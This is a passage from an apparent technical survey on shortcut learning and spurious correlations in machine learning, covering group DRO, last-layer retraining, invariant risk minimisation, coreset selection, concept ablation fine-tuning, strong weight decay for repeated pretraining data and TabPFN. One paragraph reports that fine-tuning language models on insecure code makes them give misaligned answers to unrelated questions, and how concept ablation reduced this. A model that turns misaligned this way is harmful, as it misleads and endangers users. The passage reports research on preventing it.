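| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
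| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Weighting the groups equally did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others.

These results depend on strong regularisation. With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so all the group losses were close to zero and group DRO had nothing to correct. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was then 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%. With ordinary training, early stopping lowered it to 25.0%, because a network that cannot fit every example has to make some errors, and ordinary training puts them in the rare groups.

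Small groups also overfit more. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

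### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A less demanding method is based on the observation that a network can learn the intended cue but make little use of it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background agreed with the bird in every image. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images, but rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds in those images with plain grey. This was nearly as high as for a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network could recognise the birds, but its answers depended too much on the background.

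Deep feature reweighting trains a network on all the data in the ordinary way and then discards the final layer. The rest of the network turns a small, group-balanced set of images into features, and logistic regression fits a new final layer to those features. Because there can be more features than balanced examples, a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. The method repeats the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, close to the results for group DRO.

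The balanced examples should be ones the network hasn't trained on. Reusing training images worked less well, probably because the network has already fitted them, including the counterexamples, so their features make the old rule look better than it is.

This is consistent with the argument about the two teams. The network learned both cues from data in which they always agreed, and the balanced set determined which one the final layer used. However, the network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it didn't have to learn what birds look like from Waterbirds alone.

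Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the images with a digit above a second picture. When the digit always agreed with the label, a new final layer could still use the second picture if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but it had much more trouble with cars and trucks, which are harder to recognize. When the digit disagreed with the label in only 1% of the images, the network learned the vehicles well too.

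Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard key information before the last layer. They trained a new classifier on selected features from every layer and report significant gains. No choice of layer helps if the network never learned the intended cue. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts. Retraining its last layer on balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 70.9% for a network trained on images with all four shortcuts randomised.

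### Guessing the groups from a first model's mistakes

If nobody has recorded the shortcut, a model's early errors can stand in for group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a second model from the start with extra weight on those examples:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta).$$

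This method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over two image and two text datasets. It still needs a small validation set with group labels for choosing how long to train the first model and how large to make $\lambda$.

Wrong labels are a serious problem for this approach. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, the first model misclassified 50 real counterexamples and 20 mislabeled images. With $\lambda = 20$, those 20 images count as 400, so wrong labels rise from 2% of the original data to 17% of the weighted data.

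Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, randomly changed 5% of the MultiNLI training labels. On sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut, accuracy was 38.1% with ordinary training, 34.7% with group DRO and 33.4% with the two-stage method. The ranking fits the arithmetic, but I would not rely on the figures, because accuracy with ordinary training fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on normal held-out pairs, far more than I would expect from 5% noise.

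Their own method, InterpoLL, also guesses the groups from a first model's errors, but it then mixes the internal features of a typical example with up to an equal share of the features of a counterexample that has the same label. This weakens the shortcut and keeps the label correct. Without added noise, accuracy on the difficult pairs was 62.4% with ordinary training, 72.5% with group DRO and 75.6% with InterpoLL. Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a simple probe could extract the shortcut from each network's features. Extraction was easier after most earlier methods than after ordinary training, which suggests that those methods changed how the network used the shortcut but did not remove it from the features.

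Results are hard to compare between papers because every team tunes its methods differently. Alavi ran several methods with the same network and optimiser. One of the datasets, UrbanCars, contains images of cars in which a model can use two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
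| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

Liu and colleagues' method had reached 81.1% on CelebA when its developers tuned it, so methods that guess the groups seem to need more careful tuning than methods that use recorded ones. Guessing can still work on some datasets. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that needs no group labels, reached 85.6%, 88.5% and 82.4% on these three datasets, but did no better than ordinary training on another, Spawrious.

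### Learning from several environments

Data from several hospitals can supply the missing information without any record of the shortcut. Suppose the marker is right in 90% of images at one hospital and 70% at another, while a lung sign of disease is right in 80% at both. If the two cues are independent given the label, logistic regression gives a cue that is right with probability $p$ the weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best weight for the marker is 2.20 at the first hospital and 0.85 at the second, while the best weight for the lung sign is 1.39 at both.

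Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features like the lung sign. It trains the network to produce features for which one final classifier is the best possible in every environment. Training adds a penalty that grows when adjusting that classifier for a single environment would quickly reduce the error there. If the marker were right 90% of the time at both hospitals, the penalty would not rule it out. Ye and colleagues describe a successor, EIIL, that infers the environments when nobody has recorded them, which brings back the need to guess.

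It has been hard to show that this approach works. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test bed of seven datasets, each with several environments such as photographs and sketches. They compared nine algorithms and found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best of them. In the usual procedure, described in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023), researchers leave out one environment at a time for testing and choose the final model by its accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

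Later comparisons gave similar results. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), ordinary training averaged 63.3% accuracy over five of these datasets, IRM 61.6% and group DRO 60.9%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) includes a test on coloured digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed. Ordinary training scored 21.1% and IRM 21.5%, so IRM hardly reduced the reliance on colour, even though it was designed for this sort of case. The paper's own method scored 59.9%.

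The way researchers choose the final model may explain part of this. A model that uses both the marker and the lung sign is more accurate at the two known hospitals than one that uses only the lung sign. Choosing the model by its accuracy on a validation set from those hospitals will therefore favour the shortcut, even if training also produced a model that would do better at other hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing the model is incomplete.

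*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that minimising the training error and a penalty together can leave the training error higher than it needs to be, which hurts accuracy everywhere. The paper's method reduces the penalty only as far as it can while keeping the training error as low as training can make it.

More recent results do not overturn the benchmark finding. In 2025, Korakakis and colleagues tested language models on text from unfamiliar sources, without using environment labels. Three earlier methods beat ordinary training by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on average, though InterpoLL gained 3.1. Gains are much larger on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the shortcut is known and the test is designed around it. A new environment usually differs in many ways at once, and a method that corrects for one difference may not help much with the others.

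### Editing examples and choosing which to keep

Researchers can create counterexamples by editing the images. If they digitally remove the marker from every X-ray that has it, add it to every X-ray that lacks it, and keep the labels, they get a second set of 1,000 images in which the relationship between marker and label is reversed. In the combined data, the marker no longer predicts the label. Unlike reweighting, this doesn't reduce the effective sample size, because training still uses all 1,000 pairs of lungs equally. But the edited copies add no new lungs, so they don't help the network learn the disease itself.

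Text is harder to edit well. Joshi and He found in 2022 that when people revise sentences to flip their labels, a model may learn only the kinds of change those people happened to make. Using varied edits helps with text too. Alavi trained a model on sentence pairs with 12 kinds of automatic rewriting, and using all 12 equally worked at least as well as any attempt to pick the important ones. Accuracy on the difficult pairs rose from 59.0% to 64.7%.

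Removing examples can also weaken a shortcut, or strengthen it. Coreset selection picks a small part of a dataset for training, usually to save computing time. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied its effects on ten datasets with known shortcuts. They measured the strength of a shortcut by its bias level,

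$$\max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)},$$

where $y$ is a label and $a$ a value of the shortcut feature. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, 95% of sick patients and 50% of all patients have the marker, so the bias level is 1.9. It would be 1 if the marker were equally common among sick and healthy patients.

Many selection methods score how difficult an example is, for instance by how far a trained model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Counterexamples tend to be difficult, so keeping only the easiest examples removes them. For one version of UrbanCars, the bias level was 1.92 in a random tenth of the data, 1.54 in the hardest tenth and 2.0 in the easiest tenth. With two equally common labels, a level of 2.0 means that at least one kind of counterexample had practically disappeared.

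Models trained on the hardest 40% of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 30.2% for the easiest 40%. On CelebA the order was reversed, with 38.3% for the hardest examples and 79.0% for the easiest, so difficulty isn't a safe guide to which examples are worth keeping. Scores from a pretrained network that measure how unusual an image is were only weakly related to the shortcut in the more realistic datasets, so choosing examples by these scores was less likely to increase reliance on the shortcut by accident.

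Keeping the hardest examples also failed when the subset was very small, even though it gave the lowest bias level. With 5% of Waterbirds, about 240 images and roughly the size of the diffraction dataset, leaving out the hardest 3% of images before choosing the next hardest improved worst-group accuracy. The hardest images often include mislabelled ones, and even a few of those can seriously harm training on a small set.

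Balancing the groups did not prevent this. When Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of images from each group but chose the hardest ones, the models did no better than with random images from each group, and often did worse. Choosing the easiest images loses the counterexamples, but anyone who looked only at average accuracy could miss this, because in very small subsets easy selection often gave a higher average than hard selection.

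### Removing a named concept during fine-tuning

Someone who can't change the data may still be able to say which concept the model should not use. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, relies on this. Researchers first look for directions in a language model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, using sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They then remove those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the projection is

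$$h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

In the earlier example with two neurons, a calibration patch added $(1, 1)$ to the activations and a lesion added $(1, -1)$. An image with both has activations $(2, 0)$. Removing the patch direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, leaves $(1, -1)$, which is the lesion's contribution. If this direction is removed during fine-tuning, the model cannot use it to lower its error and must fit the labels another way.

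The paper includes two kinds of task in which the shortcut held in all the fine-tuning data. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but the correct pronoun also always matched the stereotyped gender of a profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. When the researchers reversed the correlation in the test data, they found that models fine-tuned in the ordinary way had mostly learned the wrong rule. With CAFT, accuracy on those tests rose in some cases from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

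This fits the argument about the two teams, because the researchers decided which directions were unwanted. They didn't need counterexamples to do it, which could be useful when a dataset contains none.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without the divergence penalty, and the models still learned to write insecure code. With principal components, the reduction was 18-fold for one model and sixfold for another. Training on fewer examples did not explain the result, since models trained with CAFT were much less misaligned than others that wrote insecure code at the same rate. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random ones.

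CAFT failed when the researchers could not find a direction that captured only the unwanted concept. In one of the double-question tasks, the model had to separate a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns, and the researchers had difficulty isolating features for two such similar ideas. Interpreting the directions takes a lot of manual work, and automatic interpretation is not yet as good as human interpretation. A model may also store part of the concept outside the removed directions, or switch to another unintended rule that nobody thought to remove. For preventing misaligned answers, the researchers think that adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better than CAFT where such examples are available.

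### When suppressing one shortcut promotes another

The network trained on knee X-rays switched to a new shortcut whenever researchers blocked the old one. Li and colleagues described a similar problem in 2023 and named it after the game Whac-a-Mole. If this always happened, removing shortcuts one at a time would be pointless. Alavi analyses a simple linear model in which removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy for some groups but never reduces worst-group accuracy.

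In the version with noisy cues, a cue that is right with probability $p$ has a salience of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same quantity as in the example with two hospitals. The model adds the saliences of the cues that point to the correct label and subtracts those of the cues that point to the wrong one. It is right if the total is positive. Take an intended cue that is right 80% of the time (salience 1.39), a background that is right 90% of the time (2.20) and a watermark that is right 85% of the time (1.73). When only the background misleads, the total is

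$$1.39 - 2.20 + 1.73 = 0.92,$$

and the answer is correct. If researchers randomise the watermark in the training images, the model stops using it. The total becomes $1.39 - 2.20 = -0.81$, and the answer is wrong.

Without the watermark, the model loses a shortcut that happened to correct for the background, though it gives the background no more weight than before. When both shortcuts mislead, removing the watermark improves the total from −2.54 to −0.81, and removing the background as well makes it positive. In general, the model is right whichever shortcuts mislead once the intended cue's salience exceeds the combined salience of the remaining shortcuts, so researchers can leave some weak shortcuts in place.

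Photographs of birds with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark, showed the same pattern. Randomising the background reduced accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. With four shortcuts planted in pictures of cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy rose from zero to 70.9% when the edits covered all four. But this gave no protection against other shortcuts. When Alavi added four more that the edits did not cover, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the new shortcuts were misleading.

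This account doesn't fully explain the knee X-rays, where the network began using a cue it hadn't used before, because in Alavi's model every predictive cue already has some weight. Gradient starvation is a more likely explanation, since blocking the dominant shortcut leaves an error that the network can reduce by learning an unused one.

Edits can also go wrong. A program that replaces a background may damage the bird or turn it into another species, and the old label is then false. Researchers often use a second model, a validator, to reject such edits, but it makes mistakes. For equally common labels, Alavi derives the largest share of bad edits that the linear model can tolerate:

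$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}.$$

Here $p$ is how often the intended cue is right, $R$ is the total salience of the shortcuts that remain, and $\sigma(R) = 1/(1 + e^{-R})$. If the intended cue is right 90% of the time and a remaining shortcut is right 80% of the time, the limit is 12.5%. If no shortcut remains, the limit is 50%.

Real networks tolerated fewer bad edits. With only the background covered, 5% bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy on the birds from 93.4% to 63.4%, although Alavi had predicted a limit of 10%. After seeing this failure, Alavi derived a corrected formula that allows for the smaller number of waterbirds and gives a limit of 3%. If a model fits every example and the uncovered shortcut agrees with every genuine label, a single bad edit can ruin the rule. Regularisation or one genuine counterexample makes this less likely.

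Alavi's procedure, PEEL, tries various edits, keeps those that change the model's output most, checks a sample for damage and retrains on the edited images. A version called MD-PEEL bases its proposed edits on the model's mistakes. When it could choose from a library of exact edits, its worst-group accuracy was 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, better than any method that used group labels. With edits made by an image generator, its accuracy was only 80.0% and 72.0%, and on CelebA it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

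The library contained exactly the edits needed for the shortcuts in those benchmarks, so it supplied most of the outside information. Alavi also discloses that AI assistants helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, which makes independent replication more important than usual. In simulations of the linear model, the rule for adding saliences did not match the fitted models in 0.39% of 7,680 cases.

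## Supplying knowledge that a small dataset lacks

Removing a shortcut usually requires some knowledge of the shortcut. Developers can also add knowledge about the task itself, such as how large a model's weights are likely to be, what processes usually produce tables of data, or what physics predicts an instrument will record. This narrows the range of rules that fit a small sample. But the added knowledge can be wrong, and even correct knowledge may not exclude the shortcut.

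### Weight decay as a belief about the weights

Weight decay, the commonest form of regularisation, adds a penalty on large weights to the average training loss $L$:

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2.$$

With this penalty, a step of gradient descent becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

so each weight shrinks by a small fraction at every step unless the data keep pulling it away from zero.

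The penalty amounts to a belief, held before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If $L$ is the average negative log-probability of $n$ labels, Bayes' rule makes the most probable weights those that minimise $nL(w) + \sum_j w_j^2/2\tau^2$. Dividing by $n$ gives the penalised loss above, with

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n\tau^2}.$$

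If the belief stays the same and the dataset shrinks to a tenth of its size, $\lambda$ should rise tenfold. The correspondence is only approximate for large networks, where weight decay also affects how fast the network learns.

This belief concerns only the size of the weights. In the two-feature example, the solution with the smallest weights relied on the shortcut, so stronger weight decay can reduce overfitting while leaving a shortcut in place.

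### Repeating a fixed amount of text

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so text is becoming scarce even for developers of language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) investigated how well a model can perform when trained on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. The standard approach is to train larger models and repeat the text, but both eventually caused overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained with its best number of repetitions.

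Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.1, but the best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, and the researchers fitted it with

$$\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model from the standard approach.

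Ensembling lowered the loss further. It means training several models separately, here with different random seeds, and combining their predictions. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ models has an error variance of

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{K}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and adding more models can never reduce it by more than half. Kim and colleagues averaged the models' log-probabilities for each token, and the loss approached its limit at a rate close to $1/K$ as the number of models, $K$, grew. Three models of 300 million parameters together achieved a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

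A large ensemble worked best when its members were somewhat overfitted. Training them for longer with less weight decay lowered the predicted limit for 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that could explain this. According to the theory, when several features are each enough to classify most examples, a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

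If only some members of an ensemble learn a shortcut, the others can outvote them. But if the shortcut is so easy that every member learns it, the resulting error is in the shared part, $\rho\sigma^2$, which adding members does not reduce.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also had an eight-member ensemble generate text and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on both that text and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

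### How far the text stretches

Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as data efficiency by estimating how much more text the standard approach would need to reach the same loss. A data efficiency of 2 means it would need twice as much. Researchers have since tried other ways to get more from a fixed amount of text.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage $x$ and also on a copy $\tilde x$ with random tokens hidden:

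$$L(x) + \lambda L(\tilde x).$$

Hiding tokens makes it harder for a model to use an incidental detail, such as a rare name, to recognise a passage it has memorised. The method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317.

Xu and colleagues also found that weak regularisation in an earlier comparison had made diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, seem better suited to scarce text than ordinary models. Replacing the usual weight decay with strong weight decay lowered the diffusion model's loss from 3.60 to 3.48 and the ordinary model's from 3.88 to 3.42, slightly lower than the diffusion model's.

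In Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, an existing language model wrote up to 32 new versions of each document. Joining all the versions of one document into a single long text worked better than shuffling them separately, and inserting explanations between parts of the original worked best. The existing model had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so it may have contributed knowledge that the original documents lack. The researchers argue that this added knowledge does not explain all of the gain. A model trained on such text could also pick up the existing model's errors and habits.

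In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to build an ensemble by saving many versions of a model during a few long training runs. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saved the model at each low point, and trained each new version partly to match the predictions of the one before. They then used held-out text to set each version's weight in the ensemble.

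| Method | Original text | Data efficiency | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one 1.4-billion-parameter model | 200 million tokens | 2.09 | Standard approach |
| Ensemble of five such models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 | Standard approach |
| Hidden tokens | 200–400 million tokens | about 1.3 | Strong weight decay |
| Rewritten documents | 200 million tokens | 1.48–1.80 | Strong weight decay |
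| Saved versions, scaled up | 100 million tokens | about 12.9 | A different, weaker baseline |

The last figure cannot be compared with the others, because an ordinary ensemble already scored about 10 on the same scale. For infinitely large models, Kim and colleagues extrapolate efficiencies of 2.29 with weight decay alone and 5.17 with unlimited ensembling. The measured values, 2.09 and 3.75, are more reliable.

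How much weight decay works best depends on the rest of the training setup. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut a fitted measure of overfitting by about 70%, but made models worse when they saw each text only once. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens and found that using 64 sequences per training step instead of 512 lowered its best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. This is probably because smaller batches make each step noisier. With the smaller batches, a weight decay of 0.3 was enough for this model. Min's dataset was also five times as large as the one Kim and colleagues used, which on its own should reduce the need for weight decay.

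Another of Min's changes removed an unintended pattern. Training programs usually join short documents into fixed-length sequences. If the same documents stay together on every pass, a model can learn their accidental order. Min joined the documents differently on each pass, which lowered the loss from 3.124 to 3.064 with 512 sequences per step. Min describes the benefit more generally as regularisation, so removing the accidental pairs may explain only part of it.

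Repetition cannot replace new text indefinitely. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a formula in which $D$ tokens, repeated without limit, are worth at most

$$D(1 + R^*)$$

tokens of fresh text. For a model of 600 million parameters with 20 tokens of original text per parameter, their fitted values give an $R^*$ of about 4. For a model ten times as large, with the same ratio, $R^*$ would be about 1.6, although this goes well beyond the sizes they tested. They also used 512 sequences per step throughout, which Min found to be too many for repeated data, so a better method might raise these limits.

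Nearly all these gains are reductions in loss on held-out text from the same source as the training text, so they are evidence that the models overfit less, but not that they rely less on shortcuts.

### Learning from generated tables

Much small-sample research uses tables, with a row for each patient or experiment and a column for each measurement. TabPFN is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables to make predictions from real ones. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that brought it wide attention.

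A program generates each artificial table from a random set of causal relationships. It fills some columns with random numbers and computes the others from them, using randomly chosen functions and added noise. It then picks one column as the label and hides its values in some rows. The transformer learns to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the table. After training, it can take a real table with some labels missing and predict them all in a single pass, without changing its weights.

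This training approximates a Bayesian calculation, which *From keypoints to classifications*, an application to posture screening, writes as

$$p(y \mid x, D) \propto \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(D \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi.$$

Here $\phi$ is a mechanism that could have produced the table $D$, and $p(\phi)$ is how often the program generates that mechanism. The prediction for a new row $x$ averages over all mechanisms, giving more weight to those that explain the table well. The transformer learns to approximate this average because its training loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs, given the rows it has seen.

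An example with two columns and two possible mechanisms shows how this approach handles shortcuts. The label agrees with column A 90% of the time under the first mechanism and with column B 90% of the time under the second. Both mechanisms are equally likely beforehand. If A matches all eight labels and B matches six, the first mechanism makes the data 81 times as likely as the second does, so it gets almost 99% of the weight. But if both columns match all eight labels, each mechanism keeps half the weight, and for a new row in which the columns disagree, each label gets a predicted probability of 50%.

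This uncertain prediction is better than a confident wrong one, because it shows that the table doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. But if the program generated the second mechanism four times as often as the first, the prediction would follow column B with 74% probability. TabPFN's artificial tables contain no information about what a real column means, so TabPFN cannot learn from them to prefer a blood test to a hospital code.

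According to *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs*, the transformer compares the columns within each row and then the rows within each column, and its result does not depend on the order of rows or columns. It therefore avoids a problem with language-model prompts, where the order of the examples can change the output. The default version was trained only on artificial data, so it cannot have memorised public test tables.

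Hollmann and colleagues report that TabPFN outperformed all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. For classification, TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest alternatives tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. The usual alternative is gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The 2025 TabArena benchmark, two of whose developers also worked on TabPFN, found that pretrained models excelled on smaller tables but that boosted trees remained competitive overall. An independent comparison, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found no general advantage for the newer models. A team with a small clinical table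 has good reason to try both.

TabPFN is normally trained on artificial tables in which the same mechanism generates the complete rows and the rows to predict, so the training does not prepare it for a distribution shift. In 2024, Helli and colleagues trained a version on tables whose causal relationships drift over time. On 18 datasets with such drift, their version reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest alternative. The approach works only if the real drift resembles the generated drift, and a new hospital or instrument may change the data in some other way.

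### Simulations and symmetries

When researchers understand the process that produces their data, they can simulate it. A simulator provides as many labelled examples as they want, but its results differ from reality. Suppose someone estimates a quantity, such as the brightness of a diffraction ring, from $n$ measurements with standard deviation $\sigma$. A simulator predicts the same quantity with an unknown error of typical size $b$. The best combination of the two has an error variance of

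$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{1}{b^2}}.$$

The simulator therefore adds as much information as $\sigma^2/b^2$ extra measurements, however many times it runs. If $b$ is a fifth of $\sigma$, that is 25 measurements, which would double the information in a dataset of 25 but add only a tenth to a dataset of 250.

Training a network on simulated examples is more complicated, because a simulation can be accurate about the intended cue and wrong about everything else. Such a simulation may still be good enough. Simulated diffraction patterns seem to have taught one of the titanium networks to use the Bragg reflections. Errors in the intended cue do more harm. In rolled metal, for example, many crystals point the same way, which makes some rings brighter than expected from the amount of each phase. A network trained on simulations of randomly oriented crystals could misread those rings.

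Combining simulated and real data can create a shortcut, just as adding a second detector can. If most of the examples rich in β are simulated and most of the others are real, a model can predict β from the absence of detector noise. Giving both kinds of data the same mix of labels avoids this.

Researchers can also vary the properties that a simulator reproduces inaccurately. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. Because the textures were random, the network could not use them to predict an object's position. The method works only for properties that the researchers think to vary.

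A symmetry is a change to the input that should leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, for instance, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. If $g$ is the rotation, $E$ the energy and $F$ the forces, then

$$E(gx) = E(x), \qquad F(gx) = g\,F(x).$$

A network that satisfies these equations by design does not have to learn them from examples. In 2022 Batzner and colleagues reported that NequIP, a network of this kind for simulating atoms, outperformed existing models with up to a thousand times less training data.

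Building a symmetry into a network excludes only the rules that violate that symmetry. A network that ignores position can still use the presence of a metal marker in an X-ray, though not its location. Imposing a symmetry that does not hold removes useful information. For example, a network required to give the same answer for a chest X-ray and its mirror image could not recognise a heart on the wrong side of the body.

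### Activation functions tuned to a domain

Researchers can also build in a preference without stating it in words or equations, by tuning part of a network's design on related data. Two 2026 papers do this with activation functions, the simple curves that each unit of a network applies to its input. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced a transformer's standard curves with adjustable ones made of straight segments. They first trained the weights and curves together, sharing the curves across several networks to keep them from fitting one network's weights too closely. Then they fixed the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

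On adding four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times as fast as standard ones, and their results varied less between random seeds. For copying sequences, the researchers adjusted the weights on lengths of 2 to 10 and the curves on lengths of 2 to 15. This improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not completely solve the task. The longer examples gave the procedure information about which change of conditions mattered, much as data from a second hospital would.

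The gains rarely carried over to other tasks, except closely related ones such as adding numbers written backwards. Many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for.

In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to seven datasets of ordinary language, computer code and school mathematics, training over 6,000 small models. Tuned curves helped on all seven, although the new networks reused only 128 numbers from the tuning stage. Curves tuned on language worked well on code and about as well as standard curves on mathematics, while curves tuned on mathematics did worse than standard ones on language and code. In mathematics, tuning raised accuracy by 1.3% for models trained on all question types and by 3.5–7.5% for models trained on a single type.

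The curves depended on structure in the data, since curves tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly. But a network's design can also fit an incidental feature of a dataset. Some curves that helped on Shakespeare's works did worse than standard ones on other text, which the researchers attribute to the layout of the plays, with its repeated speaker names.

The largest model had 120 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether the gains persist in larger models. Tuning also needs data, and a laboratory with 250 examples would probably have to tune on a larger collection. The failures of transfer suggest that this collection should be very similar to the laboratory's own data.

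### Choosing which examples to label or keep

Knowledge can also guide the choice of examples. In active learning, a model trained on a few labelled examples helps choose which others an expert should label next. The simplest version picks the examples the model is least certain about.

Whether this finds counterexamples depends on what the model has already learned. At the first hospital in the earlier example, the metal marker was right 90% of the time and a lung sign was right 80% of the time. A model that uses both gives its answer a probability of 97% when they agree and 69% when they disagree, so it would send the disagreements to the expert. A model that uses only the marker gives its answer a probability of 90% in both cases, so it would not single out the disagreements.

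In experiments by Tamkin and colleagues in 2022, pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when examples were chosen for labeling based on the model's uncertainty, partly because this method selected objects on unusual backgrounds. Models without pretraining gained nothing from the method or did worse. Pretraining can therefore help a model find counterexamples, although it can also make the model sensitive to irrelevant traces left by the camera.

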